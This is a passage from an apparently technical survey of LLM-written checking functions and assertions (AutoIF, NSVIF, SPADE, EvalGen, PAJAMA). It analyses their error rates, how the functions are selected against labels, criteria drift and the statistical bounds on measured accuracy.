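For q = 40% this is 35%, and for q = 60% it is 65%. With eleven functions, the figures are 25% and 75%. A larger vote therefore makes mistakes less likely when the model makes them less than half the time, and more likely when it makes them more often than that.

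### Errors in the printed examples

In the conference version of the paper, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) print functions from the finished data, and some contain this boundary error. The function for "under 50 characters" accepts a response of exactly 50 characters, and the one for "under twenty words" accepts a response of exactly 20 words.

A third function is meant to check that a five-line verse rhymes AABBA, but it compares only the last character of each line and tests for the pattern AAABB. The verse printed beside it ends its lines with "bright", "might", "false", "horse" and "course", so it does not rhyme AABBA. The verse still passes, because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops. Only two of the five printed functions that check a single instruction are correct.

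Two further examples combine two instructions each, and both printed functions reject the response printed beside them. One instruction is to use words common in weather forecasts, but its function requires every word to be on a list of 15 weather terms, so it rejects any response containing "the". The other is to make each word's Scrabble score higher than the last. Its function correctly rejects "Sky Rain Wind Storm", since "Sky" scores 10 and "Rain" scores 4. Dong and colleagues describe the printed responses as accepted by more than 80% of the functions. Either enough of the other functions for these instructions accepted the responses, or the table pairs the wrong entries. An error rate can't be estimated from seven examples chosen for display, but they show that serious faults can pass all the filters.

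Back-translation would not catch the boundary errors even if it worked perfectly. The faulty function for characters translates as "at most 50 characters", which is true of any response under 50 characters, so the classifier should find no contradiction. Functions that are too strict also pass, because the pipeline drops only those that contradict the instruction, and "at most 40 words" neither follows from "fewer than 50 words" nor contradicts it. The step is better at catching reversals, since "at least 50 words" does contradict the instruction. Because it compares each function with the original wording, it can catch a reversal even when every function and test case shares it.

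### Do tests repeat the mistakes in the code?

AutoIF's prompt asks for the function first and the cases second, so the model can see its own code when it writes the cases. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of this order on ordinary programs. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to tasks from three programming benchmarks. For each task, the researchers kept the wrong program that failed the fewest reference tests. They excluded programs that crashed, so the remaining faults were the kind an execution filter misses.

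The model that had written the faulty program then wrote tests for it. A test detected the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. Tests written in the same conversation, after the code, detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

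The faulty code seems to have affected mainly the tests' expected outputs. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests, yet they detected more faults. A test that triggers a fault still misses it if the expected output is wrong too, as with the 50-word texts labelled "yes". AutoIF could reduce this risk with little extra computation by requesting the test cases in a separate call that contains only the instruction. Even the tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults in this experiment, though the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to find.

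Other studies of generated code suggest that test cases add more variety than extra functions do. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that wrong solutions from the same model tended to fail the same tests, while the test cases that models wrote differed more. Functions that fail on different cases may also be less independent than they look. Nogueira and colleagues inspected programs with different patterns of failure and found that many had the same fault.

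*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written by language models miss errors in human-written programs much more often than errors in model-written ones. That bias matters less for AutoIF, because all the functions it tests come from a model.

### What the training results show

Dong and colleagues evaluated their filters by training a model on the resulting data. The table shows results for Qwen2-7B. The larger Qwen2-72B wrote the instructions, functions and cases. The first IFEval column gives the percentage of prompts whose response follows every instruction, and the second gives the percentage of individual instructions followed. Both use IFEval's "loose" scoring, which allows extras such as an introductory line. The FollowBench column gives the average percentage of constraints met.

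| | IFEval, prompts | IFEval, instructions | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| Trained with all filters | 46.6 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| Change without back-translation | −0.8 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Change without quality scores | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.3 |
| Change without cross-checking | −1.6 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Change without any of these filters | −2.2 | −3.8 | −2.6 |

Cross-checking contributed more than either of the other two filters. Without any of the three, training improved the model by only 0.8, 0.7 and 1.7 points, so the filters account for 60% to 84% of the gain. The scores are averages over five runs, but Dong and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

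On IFEval, changing the writer model from Qwen2-72B to GPT-4 raised the trained model's score on whole prompts from 46.6 to 59.5, a much larger gain than all the filters produced. GPT-4 also wrote the instructions and responses and produced more data, so its functions account for only part of the gain. On FollowBench, the model trained on GPT-4's data scored 55.7, slightly lower than the one trained on Qwen2-72B's data.

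Raising the required pass rate for functions shrank the dataset but steadily improved the trained model. For responses, the best threshold was 0.8, and requiring every function to accept a response made the results worse. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between the quality and quantity of the data. A strict threshold for functions also makes each mislabelled case more harmful. If one case in four is mislabelled, a correct function scores 0.75 and fails a threshold of 0.8. Any filter loses some hard criteria, and a strict threshold probably loses more, because functions and cases agree most readily on easy instructions.

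The paper also reports a "pass rate" of 26% to 34%, depending on the writer model. This is the share of samples that pass the quality scoring in step 6. The paper does not report how many functions or cases survive cross-checking.

Better training results show that the filtered data were more useful on average, but they do not measure how often the functions judge responses correctly. A function that wrongly accepts responses of exactly 50 words does almost no harm in training if hardly any responses are that length, but it would be a poor choice for a benchmark where many are. A function that barely measures quality can also provide a useful training signal, like the line counter that raised a model's mathematics score.

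### Later checkers compared with labels

Most later systems filter their functions less than AutoIF does. RLCF uses neither cross-checking nor back-translation for its checklist programs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardAgent, which extracts constraints on length, format and keywords from an instruction and writes a Python function for each. If a function raises an error, the model uses the error message to repair the function, but no step tests whether the function's verdicts are right.

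The researchers tested RewardAgent on 444 pairs of responses, in which one response met every constraint and the other broke at least one. The system chose the better response in 75.5% of pairs with the instruction checker and 60.4% without it. The rest of the system, which checks facts and predicts human preferences, was the same in both runs, so the functions evidently added useful information.

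The same group's next system, VerIF, uses code only for constraints on length, format and keywords, and leaves style and content to an LLM judge. In *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the researchers compared the two kinds of checker on the same benchmark:

| Constraints that the worse response breaks | Generated code | QwQ-32B as judge | Code and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, format or keywords | 60.6% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
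| Style or content | 13.2% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| All pairs | 48.6% | 37.4% | 58.1% |

Choosing at random would be right half the time. The scores far below that are probably due to ties, where a checker gives both responses the same verdict and is counted as wrong. On the constraints that suit code, it was nearly twice as accurate as the judge, but it still failed to pick the better response in about 39% of those pairs.

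That result seems to conflict with another in the same paper. The researchers manually checked the functions that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote for VerIF's training data and found "nearly no errors". The difference may lie in how the two datasets state their constraints. For the training data, the model wrote each function from a separate, explicit constraint. In the benchmark, the constraints are embedded in a longer request, so a model must first find them. If it overlooks or misreads one, the function may correctly implement the model's reading of the request and still check the wrong thing.

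### NSVIF and its 820 labelled responses

The most detailed comparison with labels is in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They built VIFBench, a set of 820 English writing tasks with one response each. Of the responses, 391 follow all their instructions and 429 do not. Each task combines two to ten constraints, drawn from ten types. Two types, tone and topic, require judgment to check, while the others, such as word counts and required keywords, are suited to checking by code.

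NSVIF first has a language model split the instruction into separate constraints and write a logical formula that connects them. The model then writes a Python function for each constraint suited to code and a short judging prompt for each of the others. A logic solver combines the results into one verdict. If a function crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If those fail, an LLM judge decides that constraint instead.

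With GPT-4.1 in every role, the verdict accuracies were:

| Method | Verdict accuracy | Bad responses accepted | Good responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 57.4% | 347 | 2 |
| Several judging roles that debate | 78.4% | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF without generated functions | 84.1% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 95.0% | 23 | 18 |

Comparing the last two rows is the fairest way to measure what the functions add, because both methods split the instruction and use the solver. Generated functions cut the errors from 130 to 41.

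Su and colleagues traced all 41 remaining errors. In 24 of them, GPT-4.1 had altered the response when passing it to the checker, so the checker examined the wrong text. Another 12 came from judgments of tone or topic. In four, the model could not produce a working function for the constraint, and the substitute judge got it wrong. In the last, the model had added a constraint that was not in the instruction. None came from a generated function that received the right text and misjudged it.

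This is strong evidence that a capable model can write correct functions for precisely worded criteria, but the benchmark favours code. Its instructions specify details that most users leave open, such as whether titles count towards the word limit. The labels for these constraints are also based on Python checks, so a generated function that counts words as the benchmark does will match its labels, even where a human reader might disagree. Su and colleagues sampled a tenth of the responses to check tone and topic themselves.

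Su and colleagues chose Python because language models reportedly write it best, and this choice may also have helped. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) supports it, since models in its experiments wrote substantially better checkers in Python than for a logic solver.

NSVIF writes new functions for every response, so it loses the main efficiency advantage of code. With GPT-4.1, it used about 159,000 input tokens per response, 160 times as many as the plain judge.

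The results also depend heavily on the writer model. With GPT-4o, NSVIF's accuracy fell to 84.4%, partly because the model missed the rule about ignoring titles and wrote incorrect word counters. Accuracy fell to 60.4% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 tasks, often by writing code for something that needs judgment. For example, its code might check whether a text was about technology in education by searching only for the word "education".

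Su and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini works better as a plain judge than in NSVIF, because its F1 score is 66.6% as a judge and 37.3% in NSVIF. F1 combines the share of accepted responses that are good with the share of good responses accepted. A checker that accepts everything has an F1 of 64.6% on this benchmark, only two points below the plain judge. NSVIF gives the correct verdict slightly more often than the judge, 60.4% of the time against 54.1%. Neither is much use as a filter, since NSVIF rejects about three quarters of the good responses and the judge accepts about 84% of the bad ones.

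## SPADE: assertions chosen against outputs labelled by developers

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early system for filtering generated checks, uses labels from people. By contrast, AutoIF takes its labels from the model that writes the functions, so the same mistake can affect both the labels and the functions. SPADE is designed for developers who run one prompt on many inputs, for example to tell each customer of a film service why it recommends a particular film. It writes yes/no scoring functions, called assertions, and keeps a small set that rejects most of the outputs labelled bad and few of those labelled good. The labels allow it to discard functions that run properly but give wrong results. However, a few dozen labels leave many possible failures untested, and a follow-up study found that people change their criteria while labelling.

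### Assertions from the history of a prompt

Developers often revise a prompt because they have seen a bad output. For example, if film recommendations mention a customer's ethnicity, the developer adds an instruction not to mention it. Each addition reveals a requirement, so SPADE compares every version of the prompt with the previous one. GPT-4 lists the criteria that the changes imply, then writes one or more Python assertion functions for each. A function may ask a language model a yes/no question, so some assertions rely on an LLM judge.

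Reading every version of a prompt recovers instructions that the developer later deleted to save money, but it also produces near-duplicate assertions. One prompt for summarising lectures had 14 versions and led to ten assertions about the lecture's central thesis. Other assertions don't test the intended criterion. For criteria such as "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the response for phrases such as "unrelated". These functions run on any text, but they can't recognise a response that goes off topic.

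### Coverage and false failures

SPADE runs every candidate on every labelled output and counts a crash as a rejection. This rule would be risky without labels, but with them developers can check whether it rejects good outputs. The execution filter discarded function `a` from the bullet-point example because it crashed on the refusal and the empty text. Both of those responses were bad, so under SPADE's rule the function would give the right verdict on all six responses.

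A set of assertions rejects an output if any one of them does. Two quantities describe how well the set works:

- coverage = bad outputs rejected / all bad outputs
- false failure rate = good outputs rejected / all good outputs

Adding an assertion never lowers coverage or the false failure rate. Assertions that are acceptable separately may therefore be unacceptable together. For example, twenty assertions that each reject a different 2% of the good outputs together reject 40% of them. SPADE therefore chooses the whole set at once. It looks for the smallest set with coverage of at least c and a false failure rate of at most t, where the developer picks c and t.

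A standard solver can handle this as an integer linear program, a problem with whole-number variables and linear constraints. Let xⱼ be 1 if the set includes assertion j, and 0 otherwise. For each bad output, a variable uᵢ may be 1 only if the set includes an assertion that rejects it. For each good output, a variable zᵢ must be 1 if the set includes any assertion that rejects it. The program is then

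minimise Σ xⱼ, subject to Σ uᵢ ≥ c × (number of bad outputs) and Σ zᵢ ≤ t × (number of good outputs)

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But with at most 106 candidates per prompt, the solver took little more than a second.

### Six outputs and four assertions

Suppose the developer of the film recommendations has labelled six outputs, and GPT-4 has written four assertions:

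| Output | Label | At most 100 words | At most 150 words | No mention of ethnicity | Contains "science fiction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 80 words, says "sci-fi" | good | pass | pass | pass | reject |
| 2: 90 words, says "science fiction" | good | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3: 60 words, says "sci-fi" | good | pass | pass | pass | reject |
| 4: 180 words, says "science fiction" | bad | reject | reject | pass | pass |
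| 5: 120 words, says "science fiction" | bad | reject | pass | pass | pass |
| 6: 85 words, says "sci-fi", mentions ethnicity | bad | pass | pass | reject | reject |
| Coverage | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| False failure rate | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

None of the four assertions crashes, so a filter that checks only for crashes keeps them all. Each passes some outputs and fails others, so a check for variation would keep them too. Together they reject every bad output, but also two of the three good ones.

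Suppose the developer requires full coverage and a false failure rate of at most 20%. Only the 100-word check rejects output 5, so the set must include that check. That leaves output 6, which the ethnicity check and the genre check both reject. The genre check would add two false failures, so the solver picks the ethnicity check. The 150-word check is redundant because the 100-word check rejects every output that the 150-word check rejects. The labelled filter keeps two assertions, which together classify all six outputs correctly.

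### Failures missing from the labelled outputs

If the developer had not labelled output 6, the ethnicity check would have caught nothing, and the solver would have kept only the 100-word check. The pipeline would have lost a correct and important assertion because the sample was small.

SPADE addresses this with a relation called subsumption. One assertion subsumes another if it rejects every output that the other rejects. For example, the 100-word check subsumes the 150-word check. Subsumption follows from what the assertions check, so it can hold for failures that nobody has labelled. GPT-4 reads all the candidates and lists the pairs in which one subsumes the other. A labelled output can then disprove a pair if the supposedly broader assertion accepts it and the narrower one rejects it. Two of the researchers checked GPT-4's pairs and found 82% of them correct on average.

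The second version of the program minimises

(assertions kept) + (assertions dropped that no kept assertion subsumes)

Dropping the 150-word check still lowers the total by one. Dropping the ethnicity check leaves the total unchanged, because that check moves from the first count to the second. The formula therefore allows either choice for such assertions, but in the published results the solver kept all those that stayed within the limit on false failures.

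### Results on nine pipelines

Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE on nine prompts from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications on language models. The tasks included reviewing code and suggesting outfits. Each prompt had between 46 and 106 labelled outputs, about 75 on average. A developer supplied the labels for only the outfit prompt. The researchers labelled the outputs for the other eight, and ChatGPT generated the inputs for six of those.

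They required coverage of at least 60% and a false failure rate of at most 25%. The baseline tests each assertion separately and keeps it if its own false failure rate is within the limit. The table gives the total number of assertions and the average rates over the nine prompts:

| Method | Assertions kept | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every candidate | 416 | 100% | 100% |
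| Test each assertion separately | 235 | 99.7% | 32% |
| Smallest set | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| Set chosen with subsumption | 168 | 93% | 10% |

Keeping every assertion is useless because, for every prompt, at least one assertion rejected all the outputs. Some of these crashed, while others required an exact phrase that no output contained. A filter for crashes would remove only the first kind.

According to the abstract, SPADE cuts the number of assertions by 14% and false failures by 21%. These figures are percentage points. The version with subsumption kept 42% of the candidates, compared with 56% for the baseline, and its false failure rate was 10%, compared with 32%. Testing assertions separately is not enough, as the outfit prompt shows. Each of the baseline's 67 assertions was within the limit, but together they rejected 88% of the good outputs.

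The subsumption results are inconsistent. Dropping an assertion that is truly subsumed cannot change which outputs the set rejects. Every assertion that this version dropped from the baseline's set counted as subsumed, yet the results changed. The false failure rate fell from 88% to 22% on the outfit prompt, and coverage fell from 100% to 87.5% on code reviews. Some of the dropped assertions must therefore have rejected outputs that the remaining ones accepted. Pairs that GPT-4 wrongly identified as subsumption may partly explain this, although the labelled outputs should have exposed these particular errors.

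The rates are also probably too favourable, because the researchers measured them on the same outputs they used to choose the assertions. The set for workout routines rejected none of 19 good outputs. Even if the researchers had fixed that set in advance, its actual false failure rate could be as high as 15%, by the rule from the bound on crash rates.

### EvalGen: grading while the functions run

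SPADE assumes that the labels already exist. Its successor, EvalGen, collects them while the developer waits for the functions. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe the procedure:

1. GPT-4 proposes criteria from the prompt, and the user edits the list.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidates for each criterion, either as Python functions or as prompts for an LLM judge.
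3. EvalGen runs each candidate on all the outputs as soon as it is ready and removes functions that raise errors.
4. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, for as long as they like.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the grades, provided that its false failure rate is within the user's limit.

Step 3 is an execution filter, and step 5 does what it cannot. The measure of agreement, called alignment, is the harmonic mean of coverage and (1 − false failure rate):

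alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

A thumbs-down does not record which criterion the output failed, so a faulty assertion can be chosen over a correct one. In the film example, the ethnicity check makes no mistakes, but it catches only one of the three bad outputs, so its alignment is 0.5. A faulty version that also rejected the two long outputs would score 1 and be chosen instead. Four of the nine people who later tried EvalGen asked to see alignment, or to give grades, for each criterion.

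Shankar and colleagues compared SPADE and EvalGen on 84 summaries of medical conversations and 100 product descriptions. SPADE received all the labels, while EvalGen received 16 labels per task and criteria that the researchers had chosen.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
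| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better with fewer assertions, mainly because a person had removed criteria that nobody cared about. Neither system judged the outputs well. On the medical task, these rates give an accuracy of about 71%, compared with 68% for accepting every summary. On the product task, EvalGen's accuracy is about 67% and SPADE's about 55%.

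### Criteria that change during grading

Nine practitioners who had built applications on language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to list well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. Their answers on whether the assertions matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a median of 4.

The ratings were low mainly because participants were unsure of their own criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. One participant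 twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought acceptable, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

People also interpreted the same criterion differently. Two participants with a criterion about hashtags received the same function, which searched for the character "#". One wanted outputs to leave out any company named only in a hashtag, and the other wanted them to name the company without the "#". The function suited only the second participant, and more grades did not help because every candidate function made the same assumption.

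Changing one label can change which assertions a filter keeps. Suppose the developer of the film recommendations decides that 120 words is acceptable and changes output 5's label to good. The 100-word check now rejects one of four good outputs, which is over the 20% limit. The solver replaces it with the 150-word check, which it had previously discarded as redundant. A pipeline should therefore store its discarded functions and their verdicts so that it can repeat the selection whenever the labels change.

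Even random inconsistency in grading limits how accurately a function can be measured against the labels. If half the outputs are good and a tired grader mislabels 10% of each kind, a perfect function appears to have a false failure rate of 10%, and a filter with a limit of 5% would probably discard it.

The user study was small and short, and it did not measure how often people reverse a grade. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured consistency in a much harder task than counting words. They had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between the two ratings was only moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings. When Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the first ratings, the ideas it chose seemed better, but the gain disappeared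 after they corrected for changes in the researchers' standards. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant, so much of the instability may be noise rather than drift.

A similar problem can arise after grading ends if the outputs change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases where an unchanged LLM judge comes to agree less with what people want because the cases it scores or the policy have changed. The same can happen to an unchanged scoring function.

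### Why reading the code is not enough

Several EvalGen participants wanted to pick the right Python function by reading the code, without grading outputs. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers do this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a generated assertion about its output, and asked whether the assertion was correct. An assertion counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one correct output (a false failure).

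The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain language did not help overall. One incorrect assertion was meant to check whether a list contains two numbers close together, but it ignored pairs with the same value, so it would wrongly reject the answer "yes" for a list whose only close numbers are identical. Running the assertion on such an answer, labelled as correct, would expose the fault. Reading assertions is still useful for failures that the labelled outputs do not contain, but these results suggest that it misses about half of the faulty assertions.

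### What later systems kept

Work that builds on SPADE and EvalGen has mostly moved from choosing code to finding criteria and tuning LLM judges. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,087 prompts from LangChain's users, with 12,623 criteria for their outputs. It tests whether a model can name the right criteria, not whether it can implement them. Small models trained on the dataset scored about 21% higher than GPT-4o on average. However, GPT-4o had also written the reference criteria, and people checked only a sample of them.

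LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) presents a tool that compares an LLM judge's scores with human grades for each criterion. The developer rewrites the judge's prompt until the scores and grades agree well enough. Grading each criterion separately avoids EvalGen's problem with a single thumbs-down for the whole output.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weights scoring functions instead of choosing a set of them. It generates LLM judges for many criteria, adds existing metrics from a library, and fits a regression that predicts human ratings from all the scores. It needs fewer than 100 ratings. On EvalGen's product descriptions, the weighted scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.38 with the human grades, compared with 0.27 for a single LLM judge built on the same model. A weighted sum also reduces the effect of one bad function, which in SPADE's sets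 can reject an output by itself.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system designed to account for criteria drift by a team that includes several of EvalGen's designers. A language model first compares the texts in pairs and assigns scores, then derives criteria and rules from the results. Users can edit the rules or correct individual scores. Each text they label is added to a personal validation set, and Attune reports its accuracy on that set after every change. In a preliminary study with 12 practitioners, one wondered whether the criteria were "ever going to be exhaustive".

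## PAJAMA: judging programs selected by accuracy on a validation set

Shankar and colleagues chose and evaluated SPADE's assertions on the same labelled outputs. PAJAMA instead selects programs on a validation set, usually of 500 labelled examples, and Huang, Qiu and Sala measured the result on a separate test set of up to 5,000. Each example is a query with two responses and a label recording which is better. The 2025 version in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* combined 52 programs written by GPT-4o without using labels to choose among them.

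### From 80 candidates to one verdict

Huang and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. The writer model produces 80 programs. Each prompt names one of ten criteria, such as relevance, clarity or specific evidence, and shows ten labelled pairs from the validation set.
2. A text comparison removes programs that nearly duplicate an earlier one.
3. Each remaining program scores both responses in every pair. PAJAMA rescales the program's scores so that they run from 0 to 1.
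4. The program votes for the response with the higher score if the scores differ by more than a set margin. Otherwise it abstains. PAJAMA tries 15 margins from 0 to 0.14 for each program and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the validation pairs.
5. PAJAMA drops programs with an accuracy below 50% and keeps the best k of the rest. The paper gives no rule for choosing k.
6. A label model, explained below, combines the votes into a probability that the first response is better.
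7. If every program abstains or the probability is close to 50%, PAJAMA can send the pair to an LLM judge.

None of these steps checks for crashes, and the prompt requires error handling, which would hide most of them anyway. When an error is hidden, the program usually returns a default score. If this happens on both responses, the scores are equal and the program abstains. If it happens on only one, the default score may decide the vote, and the labels can be used to check whether such votes tend to be right. Selection by accuracy therefore removes many of the programs that an execution filter would remove.

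However, the accuracy in step 4 counts only the pairs the program votes on, so a program can rank higher by abstaining. Suppose a program gives one response a score of 1,000 and every other response between 0 and 10. After rescaling, the differences between the other scores are all 0.01 or less, so with a margin of 0.01 the program votes only on the pair with the extreme score. If that vote is right, the program has 100% accuracy and goes to the top of the ranking. Requiring a minimum number of votes would be an easy safeguard, but Huang and colleagues don't mention one.

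### How a label model weighs votes

A program that is right 80% of the time should count for more than one that is right 60% of the time, which rules out the plain average that ExecJudges uses. A label model estimates these accuracies from the votes alone. *The Word is Mightier than the Label* (2021) contains a compact version. Program i votes with probability βᵢ and otherwise abstains, and each of its votes is right with probability αᵢ. Either response is equally likely to be the better one, and the programs make their errors independently. Each vote for a response then multiplies the odds in its favour by

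αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)

while an abstention leaves them unchanged. If a program with 80% accuracy votes for one response and two programs with 60% accuracy vote for the other, the odds are 4 to 1.5 × 1.5, or 64% in favour of the first response. A majority vote would pick the other one.

The accuracies come from how often the programs agree. Two programs agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A satisfies

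2A − 1 = (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1)

Three programs give three such equations, which is enough to solve for their accuracies. For example, if the three pairs of programs agree 66%, 58% and 54% of the time, the accuracies are 90%, 70% and 60%. But accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% fit equally well, because reversing every vote leaves the agreement rates unchanged. Fitting a label model therefore requires assuming that most programs are better than chance. PAJAMA makes this assumption much safer by first removing programs with less than 50% accuracy on its labelled validation set.

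The assumption of independent errors is more dangerous. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), whose *Snorkel* framework PAJAMA draws on, give an extreme example with ten voters. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates the first five to be 100% accurate and the others 50%. Snorkel can search for such dependencies and allow for them, but Huang and colleagues say only that they use a standard label model. By step 6 they also have each program's accuracy on labelled data, which they could use to set the weights directly.

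The 2025 version, *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that the label model reached 82.2% accuracy on one dataset with 52 programs, a 5.2% improvement over a majority vote. The 2026 paper does not repeat the comparison.

### Accuracy on five datasets

Huang and colleagues tested PAJAMA on five collections of response pairs. The table compares PAJAMA with two LLM judges. Coverage is the share of test pairs on which the committee reaches a verdict. The remaining pairs received random verdicts.

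| Dataset (source of test labels) | Test pairs | Programs kept | Coverage | PAJAMA | GPT-5 (Thinking) | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (GPT-4) | 5,000 | 21 | 99.2% | 81.1% | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| Prometheus (GPT-4) | 5,000 | 8 | 95.9% | 88.8% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| Preference-700K (people and models) | 5,000 | 15 | 96.1% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| MultiPref (people) | 1,700 | 16 | 95.9% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 74.9% |
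| PandaLM (people) | 894 | 14 | 89.5% | 70.4% | 82.6% | 81.9% |
| Average | | 14.8 | 96.6% | 78.11% | 85.72% | 87.77% |

The paper compares PAJAMA's 78.11% with the 85.72% of GPT-5 (Thinking), which it calls the strongest proprietary judge. But GPT-4.1 scored 87.68% in the same experiment, and the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly higher, so PAJAMA trails the best judge by nearly ten points. These averages give larger datasets more weight, and PAJAMA's unweighted mean over the five datasets is 76.07%.

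On JudgeLM and Prometheus, which supply more than half of the test pairs, accuracy means agreement with GPT-4. People supplied all the test labels for MultiPref and PandaLM. PAJAMA came within three points of Qwen2.5-14B on MultiPref but was more than eleven points behind on PandaLM. One possible reason is that PandaLM's validation labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so PAJAMA selected programs for agreeing with GPT-3.5-Turbo but was tested on agreement with people. PandaLM also has the lowest coverage, and accuracy was about 73% on the pairs where the committee reached a verdict.

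Huang and colleagues removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the close comparisons that a judge would face in practice.

### How good a guessing program can look

Suppose all 80 programs merely guessed. With 500 validation pairs, the measured accuracy of each would have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 points

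If the programs guessed at random, about half would pass the 50% cut. The luckiest would score about 55% on the validation set, and the best 15 would average about 53%. A committee of those 15 would still be right only half the time on new pairs. MultiPref has only 170 validation pairs, so the luckiest of 80 guessing programs would score about 59% on it.

A bound that holds for all the programs at once takes the same steps as the one for crash rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a program's measured accuracy on n pairs is off by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Adding this up over M programs and setting the total to d gives

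t = √(ln(2M/d) / 2n)

For 80 programs, 500 pairs and a 5% risk of error, t is 9.0 points, so a program that scores 60% on the validation set could have a true accuracy from 51% to 69%. Four times as many labels would only halve this uncertainty. Crash rates are much easier to bound. If every program completed 500 runs without crashing, we could conclude with the same confidence that all 80 crash rates are at most 1.5%.

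These figures assume that PAJAMA uses the validation set only to compare finished programs, but each prompt also contains ten of the set's pairs. A guessing program that memorised all ten would gain about one point on 500 pairs, or three points on MultiPref's 170. The choice of margin matters more. With 15 margins for each of 80 programs, there are 1,200 combinations to compare, which widens the bound to 10.4 points even if every program votes on every pair. Accuracy is even harder to measure for programs that often abstain. A guessing program that votes on only 50 pairs has a 10% chance of scoring 60% or more.

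For these reasons, we can't tell how good the selected programs are from their validation accuracies, but we can from test accuracy, provided that nobody used the test set to choose k or anything else. Only one fixed committee is tested, so we don't need to correct for picking the best of 80, and with 5,000 pairs the same formula gives a bound of only 1.9 points. PAJAMA's accuracies of 81.1% on JudgeLM and 88.8% on Prometheus are far higher than lucky guessing could produce.

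Most candidates did better than guessing. A program drawn at random from the pool was right 62% of the time on average, and a program that accurate has almost no chance of scoring below 50% on 500 pairs. Ranking the good programs is harder. If two programs have true accuracies of 62% and 64% and make unrelated errors, the worse one will score higher on 500 pairs about a quarter of the time. Such mix-ups do little harm, because the two programs are nearly equally good.

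Using the labels to select programs improved the committee. In an unweighted average over the datasets, the selected committees of 8 to 21 programs reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for fifty randomly chosen programs. Some of that gain may come from removing near-duplicates.

### Fewer labels, other writers and no criteria

Huang and colleagues conclude that a few dozen labelled examples are enough for PAJAMA. Cutting the validation data to 5%, or about 25 pairs on most datasets, changed test accuracy by at most 0.6 points. But they reduced only the data for the label model, which learns from votes rather than labels, and kept the committee selected on the full validation set. The result therefore shows that the label model's weights need little data. Selecting programs with 25 labels would be much less reliable, because a guessing program's measured accuracy would have a standard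 error of ten points, and the luckiest of 80 such programs would appear to be about 74% accurate.

The choice of writer model made a larger difference, as it did for ExecJudges:

| Writer model | Prometheus | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% | 81.1% |

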